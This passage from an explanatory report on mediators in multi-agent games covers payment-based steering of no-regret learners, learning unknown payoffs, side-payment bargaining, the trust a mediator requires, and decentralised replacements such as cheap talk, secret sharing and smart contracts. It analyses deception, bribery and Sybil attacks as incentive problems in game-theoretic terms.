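The proof describes two players in a game with a good and a bad equilibrium. After an initial period, they play the bad equilibrium whenever it remains an equilibrium under the mediator's offers. Otherwise, they choose actions for which the mediator must pay more than 1/2 in total, so a mediator with a budget of B can afford fewer than 2B such rounds. These rounds add at most a fixed amount of regret, which soon falls within the √T growth allowed for a no-regret learner. The players therefore count as no-regret learners even though they spend almost every round in the bad equilibrium.

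### When the mediator sees only what happened

In games with several moves, a player's strategy also covers situations that never arise. If the mediator can see full strategies, it can pay each player enough that the player's total payoff behaves as though everyone else were following the target. Payments never need to exceed 3, and the T^(−1/4) rate still holds.

Usually the mediator sees only the moves the players actually made. Zhang and colleagues show that in this case, for any fixed cap on the payment per round, there is a game in which steering fails.

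The example is a stag hunt with n players, in which chance picks one of n + 1 situations with equal probability. In n of them, one player moves alone and gets 1/2 for hunting hare and nothing for hunting stag. In the remaining one, the players move in turn, starting with a random player. Each gets 1 if all hunt stag, but if anyone hunts hare, the game ends at once and nobody gets anything. Players don't know which situation they are in. Everyone hunting stag and everyone hunting hare are both equilibria, but stag gives twice the welfare.

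When everyone hunts hare, a player who switches to stag loses 1/2 each time it moves alone. The mediator could cover this loss directly, but it would have to keep paying after everyone had switched, because players would still move alone just as often. To avoid this, it must pay the player only for hunting stag right before another player hunts hare. This can happen only if the player moves first in the shared hunt, which happens 1/n as often as moving alone. The payment must therefore be at least n/2. With 100 players, that is 50 times the largest payoff in the game.

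If the largest payment can grow with T, steering becomes possible again. Zhang and colleagues' method pays everyone a small bonus if all the players followed the target along the path of play. Otherwise, it pays a large amount P to each player who followed it. The bonus shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/8), while P grows in proportion to T^(1/8).

The proof is harder than for one-shot games because the target is no longer dominant. Each player has the right incentives only if the others mostly follow the target, and this is true of every player. The proof resolves this circularity by showing that a large P heavily penalises a player for straying when another already is. Players therefore rarely stray at the same time, so each has nearly the same incentives as if the others all followed the target.

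The guarantee is very weak in practice. For a game with 100 possible endings and regret of √T after T rounds, the upper bound on the average payment falls below 1 only after about 1.7 × 10¹⁵ rounds. Zhang and colleagues did not try to tighten the constants.

### Why some targets need advice

Payments can make one action better than another, but they can't make a player randomise in the right proportions. In Zhang and colleagues' example, two players each get 1 for choosing the same option and −1 for choosing differently. A third player, who makes no choice, gets −10 when the first two match and 0 otherwise. Total welfare is −8 if the first two always match. If each tosses a coin, which is also an equilibrium, welfare averages −5.

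The mediator cannot steer the players to the coin toss with vanishing payments. Learners have no regret if they play a pure equilibrium whenever the payments leave one. In such an equilibrium, they either match, which gives low welfare, or fail to match because the mediator is paying each of them at least 2. The mediator can eliminate all pure equilibria only by offering large payments, which it will then often have to make.

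The mediator can solve this problem by giving advice. If it does the randomising and tells each player what to do, "follow the advice" is a strategy without randomisation, and the mediator can reward it like any other target. It can then steer players to any correlated equilibrium. In the best correlated equilibrium of Chicken, for example, a driver told to yield is indifferent between obeying and disobeying, so a small bonus is enough to make obeying the better choice.

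### Computing the target along the way

So far the mediator has known from the start which equilibrium to steer towards. It can compute the best equilibrium first, but this may be slow in a large game, so Zhang and colleagues also give a method that computes the equilibrium while steering.

The method uses the zero-sum game from the previous section, in which a mediator gives advice and a deviator looks for profitable ways to disobey. Here the real players take the deviator's place. The payments make each player respond as though the others were obedient, so the mediator can learn from a player's disobedience where its advice conflicts with that player's interests. After every round, the mediator updates its advice to raise welfare and reduce the gains from disobeying.

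This has an unexpected benefit when players never consider some of their options. Welfare approaches the best level the mediator can reach against the deviations players do consider, which may be higher than in the best equilibrium of the full game. The mediator doesn't need to know which options players ignore.

The guarantees compare as follows, for learners whose total regret grows like √T:

| | Average payment | Directness gap | Rounds needed to halve the payment limit |
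|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot game, or full strategies visible | T^(−1/4) | T^(−1/4) | 16 times as many |
| Only realised moves visible | T^(−1/8) | T^(−1/4) | 256 times as many |
| Target computed during steering, full strategies visible | T^(−1/6) | T^(−1/6) | 64 times as many |

### Steering in practice

Zhang and colleagues tested the method for realised moves in four small games: three-player poker, a bargaining game between a smuggler and a sheriff who may take bribes, a version of Battleship on 2 × 2 grids, and a ride-sharing game. In the ride-sharing game, two drivers compete for passengers on a road network, and both get nothing if they reach the same passenger at the same time. The mediator computed the equilibrium with the highest social welfare beforehand, except in poker, where total payoffs are always zero. There it computed the equilibrium with the highest payoff for the first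 player.

The theoretical settings for the payments were too extreme to use, so Zhang and colleagues kept P constant and adjusted the bonus to the current directness gap. The learners reached the optimum in every game and for every type of equilibrium tested. In most cases, a P of 8 or less was enough to bring them exactly to the target in a finite number of rounds. A larger P worked faster but cost more. These findings are consistent with the impossibility result, which shows only that every constant P fails in some game.

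The tests favoured the mediator in two ways. Steering began after only ten rounds, so the players had little time to settle into poor strategies. They also all learned by CFR+, which never lets an action's accumulated regret fall below zero and so can switch quickly to a newly profitable action. A learner that simply adds up past payoffs would be slower. After 1,000 rounds of mutual hare hunting, its total for stag would be 600 behind its total for hare. With the payments above, stag would gain 0.5 on hare per round, so the learner would need about 1,200 more rounds to switch.

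### When the mediator doesn't know the payoffs

Yorulmaz and Başar consider a mediator that knows the rules of the game but not what the players want. The mediator can find out by offering to pay players for choosing particular actions. A no-regret learner will mostly choose an action if the payment exceeds what it gives up by doing so, and mostly avoid the action if the payment is too low.

In the stag hunt, the mediator might want to know how much a hunter gives up by hunting stag while the other hunts hare. The true answer is 0.6. The mediator proceeds as follows:

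1. It pays the other hunter 2 for hunting hare. Payoffs differ by at most 1, so the other hunter will nearly always do so.
2. It starts with the range from 0 to 1 and tests two payments for stag, 0.25 and 0.75, in separate blocks of rounds.
3. In each block, it counts how often the first hunter chooses stag while the other hunts hare. If this happens in at least three-quarters of the rounds, the payment was high enough, within a small margin of error. If it happens in at most a quarter, the payment was too low. Anything in between is inconclusive.
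4. It narrows the range and repeats the tests with payments closer together.

At 0.25 the hunter rarely chooses stag, so the mediator learns that the answer is at least 0.2. The test at 0.75 may be inconclusive because 0.75 is close to the true answer, 0.6. With two payments, at least one is always far enough from the true answer to give a clear result, so each repetition shrinks the range by at least a tenth.

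If each hunter's total regret in a block of N rounds is at most √N, the first tests need 9,216 rounds each. Narrowing the range to 0.01 requires tests of up to 92 million rounds.

For a one-shot game with n players and M joint actions, the total number of rounds grows in proportion to Mn³/ε², where ε is now the desired accuracy. The bound for an earlier method grew with the fifth power of M. No method can improve the dependence on ε by more than logarithmic factors.

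Games with several moves are harder because the mediator learns about a decision only when play reaches it. If play reaches a decision once in 100 rounds, the guaranteed number of rounds rises by a factor of 10,000. The mediator must also test each decision against every combination of the players' complete plans, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially with the size of the game.

Yorulmaz and Başar's full method combines learning with steering. It uses about T^(3/4) of its T rounds for tests, which is 10% of the first 10,000 rounds and 3% of the first million. In the remaining rounds, it advises the agents based on its latest estimates and pays them to obey. With high probability, the directness gap and the shortfall from the best equilibrium shrink in proportion to T^(−1/4), and average payments shrink in proportion to T^(−1/8), ignoring logarithmic factors.

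This answers a question that Zhang and colleagues left open: whether a mediator that sees only the moves players actually make can compute its target while steering in games with several moves. But the mediator must promise large payments. For two players and a million rounds, it must offer up to 90 times the game's largest payoff to a player who obeys when the other doesn't.

In 20 runs of the stag hunt, the players learned to follow advice almost at once. The advice was close to random at first, and the mediator took much longer to learn to recommend stag to both players. In ten runs of two-player poker, payments and both gaps also fell after an initial period. But the reported averages cover only the steering rounds, so they leave out what the mediator paid during its tests.

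A more basic limitation for a mediator that wants to maximise social welfare is that the tests can't reveal how much a player gains or loses from what others do. The player's choices don't depend on that amount, only on how its own options compare. In the prisoner's dilemma, the mediator could discover that cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 5, but not that it raises the other player's by 7, so it couldn't tell that mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection. Yorulmaz and Başar assume that the mediator already knows its own objective, which in the stag hunt was the players' average payoff.

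### Players who pay one another

The money doesn't have to come from outside. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player could promise to pay the other 6 for cooperating:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Defect | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Cooperating now earns 1 more whatever the other player does, and when both cooperate, the two payments cancel out. Such promises can sustain incentives that an outside mediator could not afford to fund indefinitely. Someone still has to enforce the promises, and a mediator is a natural choice.

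But players who can make any promise they like may use it against each other. Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, illustrate this problem, which Jackson and Wilkie had identified, with an uneven version of Chicken:

| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| Straight | 2, 0 | −10, −10 |

Welfare is highest, at 3, when the row player swerves and the column player goes straight. The row player can promise to pay the column player 20 in exactly that case. The row player would then get −19 there, and so is better off going straight whatever the column player does. The column player's best response is then to swerve. The row player gets 2 instead of 1 and never pays the 20, while welfare falls to 2.

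Geffner and colleagues prevent this by letting players make promises only in small steps. In each round of bargaining, every player can add promises to pay others or to destroy some of its own payoff, up to a fixed cap. Bargaining continues only if everyone agrees. Otherwise, the players play the game with the promises made so far.

They show how this works in a game with two options, A and B. Both players get 0 if they both choose A and −2 if they choose differently. If both choose B, the row player gets 10 and the column player −3. The column player prefers A whatever the row player does, so both choosing A is the only equilibrium, although both choosing B would give a total of 7.

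With a cap of 1 per round, the row player promises 1 more in each of six rounds, to be paid if both choose B. These promises bring the payoffs from B to 4 and 3, and both players then choose it. If anyone departs from the plan, the others stop bargaining and everyone chooses A. The threat remains credible throughout because a promise of 1 in a single round is too small to make anyone abandon A.

Geffner and colleagues prove that this works for any Nash equilibrium that small changes to the payoffs don't destroy. If a division of the highest possible welfare gives every player more than that equilibrium does, then for a small enough cap, some equilibrium of the bargaining game produces exactly that division. If players can destroy payoffs but not transfer them, they can still reach any outcome that is better for all of them than the original equilibrium.

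An equilibrium must be robust to small changes. In one of their games, both players get 5 in an equilibrium where the row player is indifferent between two actions. By making small promises in the first round and then ending the bargaining, the row player can destroy this equilibrium and force one where it gets at least 9 and the column player gets only 2.

The result shows that good agreements can be equilibria, but it does not show that learners will find them. The bargaining game has many equilibria, including bad ones, and players may disagree about how to divide the gains. Geffner and colleagues suggest a default division, such as an equal split. They did not test learning agents, and a learner might struggle to discover a plan that brings rewards only after many rounds of promises.

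### Agents that hold back for money

Regret is calculated with the mediator's payments held fixed, like the other players' moves, so it leaves out any effect of an agent's action on future offers. A more far-sighted agent might refuse to cooperate for a while to be paid more later.

With the payments for one-shot games, a single agent has no reason to stray from the target to raise its payments. The mediator doesn't raise its offers when agents stray, and the other learners move to the target whatever the agent does, so in the long run the agent's best reply is to play the target too. Zhang and colleagues' experiments used a different rule, which adjusted the bonus to the current directness gap. If the bonus rises when players stray, an agent can profit by straying now and then to keep it high.

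Two agents can earn much more by coordinating with each other than by obeying the mediator. Suppose the mediator in the stag hunt pays each hunter a bonus of 0.1 when both hunt stag, and pays 8 to a hunter who hunts stag while the other does not. Two obedient hunters get 1.1 each per round. If they instead take turns hunting hare, each gets 8 in one round and 0.7 in the next, for an average of 4.35. A no-regret learner would not keep this up, because it would have earned 4.55 by always hunting stag while its partner kept alternating. But by giving up that 0.2, each hunter earns almost four times as much as by obeying, at the mediator's expense. The agents gain more from taking turns as the payment for obeying when others don't gets larger, and the theorem for realised moves requires that payment to grow without limit.

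A mediator that has to learn the players' payoffs can also be deceived. In the test above, a hunter who gives up only 0.6 by hunting stag could refuse a payment of 0.75. It would lose 0.15 per round but convince the mediator that it gives up at least 0.7. A driver in a game like Chicken could use the same trick to make yielding look unacceptable to it, so that the mediator always tells the other driver to yield. This is the same lie that a risk-averse driver can tell ReMBo, except that here the driver tells it through its actions.

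Yorulmaz and Başar rule this out by assuming that players have no regret within each block of tests, which the mediator marks with a separate label. Players must therefore treat every new label as a new learning problem. This assumption is much stronger than no regret over the whole game, because the tests take up a shrinking share of all rounds. A player could lie in every test and its average regret over the whole game would still approach zero. Yorulmaz and Başar say that relaxing this assumption is an important direction for future work.

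Even a no-regret agent may belong to a user who plans ahead. In *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024), each user has a no-regret agent and chooses a payment policy, which sets what that agent pays the others for each combination of actions. The agents then learn to play the resulting game, and the users compare policies by their long-run outcomes. A mediator that steers such agents would also have to consider what their users might gain by changing the payments or replacing the agents.

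## What agents must trust, and how the need for trust can be reduced

Calling a mediator a trusted third party combines five separate assumptions:

1. The mediator follows the rule it has announced.
2. It pursues the agents' welfare.
3. It keeps reports and recommendations private.
4. Nobody can bribe or impersonate it.
5. It can hold agents to their decision to delegate.

### What happens when an assumption is false

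Both players in the prisoner's dilemma delegate because the mediator has promised to cooperate for both. If it breaks the promise and cooperates for only one of them, that player gets −5 and the other gets 7. The player who loses 5 could have secured at least 0 by defecting, but it has already handed its move to the mediator. A mediator that only recommends actions can't cause this loss here, because neither player would take its advice to cooperate.

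A mediator can also do exactly what it announced and still harm the agents. In Chicken, suppose the mediator threatens to go on behalf of any driver who delegates alone. A driver who withdraws while the other delegates then gets at most 2. The mediator could therefore announce that if both delegate, it will make both go with probability 5/9, and otherwise pick one at random to go while the other yields. If both go, each gets 0. Otherwise, the driver who goes gets 7 and the one who yields gets 2. Each driver expects 4/9 × 4.5 = 2, so neither gains by withdrawing alone.

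Welfare is then 4, less than half of what the drivers would get in any equilibrium of the original game. The participation constraint holds but protects the drivers very little, because the mediator's threat makes leaving unattractive. Ivanov and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming the mediator is benevolent.

Privacy matters most when the mediator recommends. The best advice in Chicken tells both drivers to yield half the time and tells only one to yield the rest of the time, which gives each driver an expected payoff of 5.25. Suppose the column driver finds out what the mediator told the row driver. The column driver then goes whenever the mediator tells both to yield. The row driver gets only 2 each time it yields, but it would get 0 by going, so it keeps obeying. The row driver's expected payoff falls to 3.25, the column driver's rises to 5.75, and welfare falls from 10.5 to 9.

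Agents' reports also need protection, sometimes from the mediator itself. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. If the bids are 10 and 6, the winner should pay 6, but an auctioneer who has seen the bids can add a fake bid of 9.9 and make the winner pay that instead. Bidders who expect this have a reason to bid less than the item is worth to them.

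Sun and colleagues illustrate bribery with a traffic game in which each of two drivers goes fast, proceeds with caution or stops. The mediator's random signals give each driver an average payoff of about 4.3. If one driver bribes the mediator to let it go fast every time while the other stops, the briber gets 7 per round, so it could pay the mediator 2 per round and still gain. The other driver's payoff falls to 2, but stopping is still its best reply to a driver who goes fast.

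The victim may not notice, because an honest mediator would send the same signal a third of the time. Ten such signals in a row would be suspicious, since an honest mediator would send them only once in about 59,000 sequences of ten. A more careful mediator could take a smaller bribe and change the signal probabilities only slightly.

Someone who can impersonate the mediator can tell the other driver to yield. An agent can also pose as several agents, which is called a Sybil attack. In an earlier example, a mediator picks one of three players at random for a machine that pays 24 and sends the others to a machine that pays 8 each, so each player's expected payoff is about 13.3. A player who registers twice holds two of the four places in the draw, which raises its expected payoff to 16 and lowers that of the other two to 12 each. Sun and colleagues consider identity checks an impractical defence,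 because software agents are more susceptible to such attacks than people.

Finally, suppose a player in the prisoner's dilemma could pretend to delegate and still choose its own move. It would defect while the mediator cooperated on the other player's behalf, and get a payoff of 7. Both players would do this, so they would both end up defecting again. Ivanov and colleagues assume that players cannot pretend to delegate.

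Binding can also fail if someone tampers with an agent's inputs. In the traffic game, a driver whose signal is "caution" while the other driver stops would gain 1 by going fast. Sun and colleagues point out that a car's owner could modify the car to misread the signal. The car's program would then follow the rule and still do what the owner wants.

### What each model requires

All the models in the table require agents to trust the mediator's rule and its goals, and to assume that nobody has bribed or impersonated it. The last column lists what else each model requires.

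| Mediator | What it observes | What it knows of payoffs | What it can do | Further trust required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markov | Who has delegated, and what those agents observe | All agents' rewards during training, none afterwards | Act for agents that delegate, for the whole commitment window | Delegation binds; agents supply honest observations and rewards |
| Punishing | Who has delegated, and every submitted action | Estimates of every agent's payoffs | Act for agents that delegate, including to hurt outsiders | Delegation binds; the payoff estimates are accurate |
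| Pareto | Who has delegated, and every submitted action | Estimates of the payoffs of agents that delegate | Act for agents that delegate, if there are at least two | Delegation binds; the payoff estimates are accurate |
| ReMBo | Each agent's reported type, once | How rewards depend on types, through a simulator | Recommend a policy to each agent publicly | Other agents obey, and punish an agent that stays out |
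| Steering | Players' moves or full strategies | The payoffs, or estimates from tests | Pay players and advise them | It can afford its promises; private advice stays private |

Guresti and colleagues made ReMBo's recommendations public so that its incentives wouldn't depend on preventing leaks. But public recommendations can reveal agents' private types. In their version of Chicken, two drivers would both follow advice to go only if both were risk-takers, so if ReMBo advises both to go, each learns the other's type.

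A steering mediator leaves every decision to the players, but its goal still matters because Zhang and colleagues' method can steer them towards a bad equilibrium as easily as a good one. In the stag hunt, a hostile mediator could pay the hunters to choose hare until both did so, and then cut its payments to almost nothing. Welfare would stay at 1.2 instead of 2, and neither hunter could improve it alone.

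Steering also fails if the mediator doesn't pay. A hunter who hunts stag alone because of a promised payment of 1.1 gets nothing if the mediator defaults. But a learner that responds only to payments it has received would soon go back to hunting hare, so its losses would be small.

An agent that has delegated loses more, and how much depends on the length of the commitment window. If a mediator in a repeated prisoner's dilemma cooperates on behalf of an agent whose partner defects, the agent receives 5 less per step than it would by defecting. It can leave after losing 5 if the window is one step, but it can lose 50 if the window is ten steps. McAleer and colleagues warn that central planning makes a system vulnerable to attack because it concentrates power. A mediator that acts for agents has the same weakness while everyone's delegation is in force.

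### How much harm a hostile adviser can do

*The power of mediators* (Fujii, 2025) calculates how far a mediator that only communicates can reduce welfare in Bayesian valid utility games. In these games, an extra player's action never lowers welfare, but it adds less the more the others are already doing. Each player receives at least as much as its action adds to welfare, and the payoffs together do not exceed welfare. Assigning volunteers to tasks can have this structure, because a second volunteer for the same task adds less than the first.

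Suppose a large chain can open a shop in either of two towns, while a small shop can open only in the first. Serving a town is worth 1, and if both shops open in the same town, the chain takes all the customers. Welfare is 2 if they open in different towns. A hostile mediator can recommend the first town to both. The chain gets 1 in either town, so it has no reason to disobey, and the small shop cannot open anywhere else. Welfare is then 1, half the optimum.

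Adrian Vetta proved in 2002 that, without private information, every Nash equilibrium of a valid utility game does at least this well. Roughgarden later extended the result to coarse correlated equilibria, which include any scheme of recommendations that players would accept from a mediator.

Fujii adds private types and compares welfare with what a planner who knew everyone's type could achieve. The price of anarchy is the worst equilibrium's share of this optimum, and the price of stability is the best equilibrium's share. When players' types are independent of one another, the worst cases over all games are:

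| | Price of anarchy | Price of stability |
|---|---|---|
| No mediator | 1/2 | about 0.63 |
| Mediator that asks for types | 1/2 | at most 4/5 |
| Mediator that already knows the types | between 0.32 and 0.44 | 1 |

The figures for the price of stability apply to basic utility games, a narrower class in which each player gets exactly what its action adds to welfare.

A mediator that has to ask players for their types therefore can't push welfare below half of the optimum if its advice has to be an equilibrium. A mediator that already knows the types doesn't have to give players a reason to report honestly, so it can do both more harm and more good. In basic utility games, it can always reach the optimum.

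The figure of 0.63 measures how much the players lose by not sharing what they know. Fujii's example is equivalent to 1,000 volunteers and 1,000 tasks, where each volunteer can do about 14 randomly chosen tasks. A coordinator who knows what everyone can do can almost always fill every task. If each volunteer chooses a task knowing only their own abilities, the group fills at most about 64% of the tasks on average, even if they agreed on the best possible plan beforehand.

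The guarantee of one half is much weaker when types are correlated, as they might be if bad weather changes every driver's plans at once. The guaranteed share then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of players, so with a hundred times as many players it is a tenth as large. The guarantee also covers only total welfare, so an individual agent can get nothing, as the small shop does in the example with the shops.

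Outside this class, the guarantee can fail even if the mediator is benevolent. In the prisoner's dilemma, any advice that the players would follow gives a welfare of 0 out of a possible 4. Within the class, the guarantee assumes that players obey only if that is in their interest and that they know the mediator's rule, so it doesn't cover a mediator that lies about its rule.

It also doesn't cover delegation, which can be more dangerous than advice. In Chicken, which is also outside the class, the worst advice that drivers would still follow has both of them go a fifth of the time and only one go the rest of the time. Welfare is then 7.2, or 60% of the optimum. The hostile delegating mediator described above reduced it to 4, a third of the optimum.

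### Replacing an adviser with conversation

Players who don't trust any mediator can sometimes replace it by talking to one another. Game theorists call this cheap talk, because sending a message doesn't directly lower the sender's payoff or bind anyone.

Suppose a mediator tosses a coin in Chicken to decide who yields. The drivers can replace the mediator by each picking 0 or 1 at random and announcing their choices at the same time. The row driver yields if the numbers match, and the column driver yields if they don't. Neither driver can bias the result as long as the other picks at random, but a driver who heard the other's number first could choose the outcome. Cryptography prevents this by letting each driver send its number in a locked form that it can open later but can't change.

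Keeping information private requires more steps. Suppose three drivers want to know how many of them are heading north, without revealing who is. Each writes down 1 if it is heading north and 0 if not, then splits that number into three random-looking parts that add up to it, such as 14, −20 and 7 for the number 1. Each driver keeps one part and sends one to each of the others. Each then announces the sum of the parts it holds, and the three sums add up to the number of drivers heading north. This method is called secret sharing. In this simple version, a driver who announces a false sum spoils the result. Other versions let agents detect and correct false sums if enough agents are honest.

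In *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators*, Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2007) work out how many players are enough for conversation among them to replace a mediator. This extends results they published with Gonen the year before. The conversation must withstand up to k players who collude for their own gain, as well as up to t players who may behave in any way. The players must send their messages over private channels that nobody can intercept.

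| Number of players | If k = 1 and t = 0 | If k = 1 and t = 1 | What else the players need |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 3k + 3t | 4 | 7 | Nothing |
| More than 2k + 3t | 3 | 6 | Known payoffs and a punishment |
| More than 2k + 2t | 3 | 5 | A way to broadcast to everyone |
| More than k + 3t | 2 | 5 | Cryptography |
| More than k + t | 2 | 3 | Cryptography and a public-key infrastructure |

The replacement in the last three rows is only approximate, so a player may still gain a little by cheating. A public-key infrastructure certifies which digital key belongs to whom.

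If somebody stops following the agreed procedure, the other players use the punishment in the second row, which leaves every deviating player worse off than the mediator's equilibrium would. With three players, they can't always set a maximum number of rounds for their conversation. Abraham and colleagues show that if there is a fixed limit, the punishment must stop working at some point before the end, so the players have to let chance determine how long they talk.

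These thresholds are tight. Below each one, some game has a mediated equilibrium that the players can't reproduce with the tools in that row, though they may still manage in other games. The thresholds also assume that messages arrive on time. *Lower Bounds Implementing Mediators in Asynchronous Systems* (2021) proves that if messages can take arbitrarily long, some mediators can't be replaced unless there are more than 4(k + t) players. With one selfish deviator and nobody malicious, that means at least five players instead of four.

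Cryptography reduces the number of players needed but doesn't remove the need for trust. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that players must then trust the public-key infrastructure instead of the mediator, although they think people may find the infrastructure more trustworthy and easier to work with. The numbers in the table also hold only if every player is a separate party. Seven players can tolerate one selfish player and one malicious one, but not a single owner who secretly runs three of the seven accounts.

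### Replacing a delegate with a contract

Agents can replace a mediator by talking to each other only if the mediator just recommends actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player still gains 5 by defecting after the two have talked. To replace a mediator that acts on their behalf, the players also need a way to commit to what they agree. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) lists reputation, a central authority, contracts and hardware as possible sources of such commitments.

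One option is a smart contract, a program on a blockchain, which is a shared record maintained by many computers. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player could deposit 6 with a contract that returns the deposit if the player cooperates and destroys it if the player defects. If only one player makes a deposit, the contract returns it immediately. Once both have deposited, a player who defects gains 5 but loses 6, so both cooperate. Depositing has the same effect as delegating to the mediator that cooperates only if both players delegate to it. In Sun and colleagues' traffic game, the threat of losing a deposit of more than 1 is enough to make a driver obey the "caution" signal.

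The contract needs data on what the players did. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that an agent can check another agent's smart contract before relying on it, but that smart contracts don't work without a reliable digital connection to the facts they depend on. A contract can easily verify a payment on the same blockchain, but it needs a sensor to verify that a car yielded at a bridge, and the drivers then have to trust whoever controls the sensor.

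Blockchains also have mediators, because someone has to decide the order in which transactions take effect. That party can see the transactions in advance. Suppose a trader offers to buy an asset for up to 105 when the price is 100. The party that orders the transactions can buy the asset at 100 and sell it to the trader at 105. Such profits are known as maximal extractable value. The contract works as written, but the trader pays 5 more than necessary.

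Requiring a cryptographic proof with every result is one of the two main ways to make sure that someone running a program for others runs it correctly. In 2023, Sun and colleagues reported that this made a neural network the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, 10–20 times slower, though the slowdown may have changed since.

The other is to monitor the program and penalise violations, which was the more common approach at the time. If a violation gains 5 and monitors catch half of all violations, the penalty has to be more than 10. This approach works badly when a violation is occasionally worth far more than usual, because the deposit has to cover the largest possible gain. Sun and colleagues mention an incident in which somebody exploited such an imbalance and caused a loss of $20 million.

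Even perfectly enforceable promises can reduce welfare, as in the uneven version of Chicken. Geffner and colleagues consider a simple remedy, in which the players vote on the promises before they play and a single objection cancels them all. They reject it as unrealistic because it would let players cancel contracts that are supposed to be binding. They prefer promises in small steps, but note that this can also be seen as mediation, with a mediator collecting the promises, ending the bargaining and enforcing the payments.

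### Learning to cooperate without a mediator

Some learning rules can find the outcome with the highest welfare without a mediator, payments or messages. Each agent sees only its own actions and payoffs. *On the Fragility of Efficiency* (Shah and Marden, 2026) describes an established rule of this kind and examines what happens if one agent doesn't follow it.

Payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Each agent is either content or discontent, and remembers a usual action and the payoff it expects from it. A content agent nearly always repeats its usual action and very rarely tries another. If its action or payoff changes, it usually becomes discontent. A discontent agent picks actions at random and, after a payoff of u, becomes content with probability

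ε^(1 − u)

where ε is a small positive number. As in Kiremitci and Sayin's method, the agents' probabilities multiply, so they are most likely to become content together at the outcome with the highest welfare.

Shah and Marden use this prisoner's dilemma:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.8 |
| Defect | 0.8, 0 | 0.2, 0.2 |

With ε = 0.01, two discontent agents both become content with probability 0.01 after mutual cooperation, about 0.004 if only one cooperates, and about 0.0006 after mutual defection. Once both are content, they almost never leave that state. In the long run, as ε approaches zero, they spend nearly all their time cooperating, although mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium of the game.

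The rule reaches the highest welfare in every interdependent game, meaning one in which any group of agents can affect the payoff of at least one agent outside it. But a small ε makes experiments and contentment rare, so learning can be extremely slow.

The result depends on every agent following the rule, and Shah and Marden show that a single faulty agent can ruin it. If one agent acts at random, the others never settle. If one agent always cooperates, the other's payoff depends only on its own action, so it learns to defect for 0.8 instead of cooperating for 0.5. Welfare then falls from 1 to 0.8, even though cooperating is the faulty agent's part of the best outcome.

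A selfish agent can exploit the rule by following the same procedure but responding twice as strongly to its own payoffs as the other agent does. The two agents then settle on the outcome that maximises the other's payoff plus twice the selfish agent's. This total is 1.5 if both cooperate and 1.6 if only the selfish agent defects, so the selfish agent ends up with 0.8 and the other with nothing. Shah and Marden also construct a rule that always leads to the outcome its user likes best, as long as everyone else follows the original rule.

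Shah and Marden prove that no better rule of this kind can solve the problem in general. If agents see only their own actions and payoffs, any rule that always leads them to the highest welfare gives some agent in some game a reason to abandon it. The proof uses an agent that follows the rule but feeds it false payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the agent replaces 0.8 with 0.9, 0.5 with 0.02 and 0.2 with 0.01. The total payoff then seems highest, at 0.9, when this agent defects and the other cooperates. A rule that maximises welfare in every game must therefore lead the agents to that outcome.

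Shah and Marden suggest that robustness may require agents to communicate or coordinate, because an agent that sees only its own payoffs can't tell when another agent deviates. A delegating mediator can at least see who has delegated. If one agent didn't delegate in this prisoner's dilemma, the mediator would defect on behalf of the other, so the agent that stayed out would get at most 0.2 instead of 0.5. Without a mediator, each agent has to trust all the others to run the agreed rule and give it their true payoffs.
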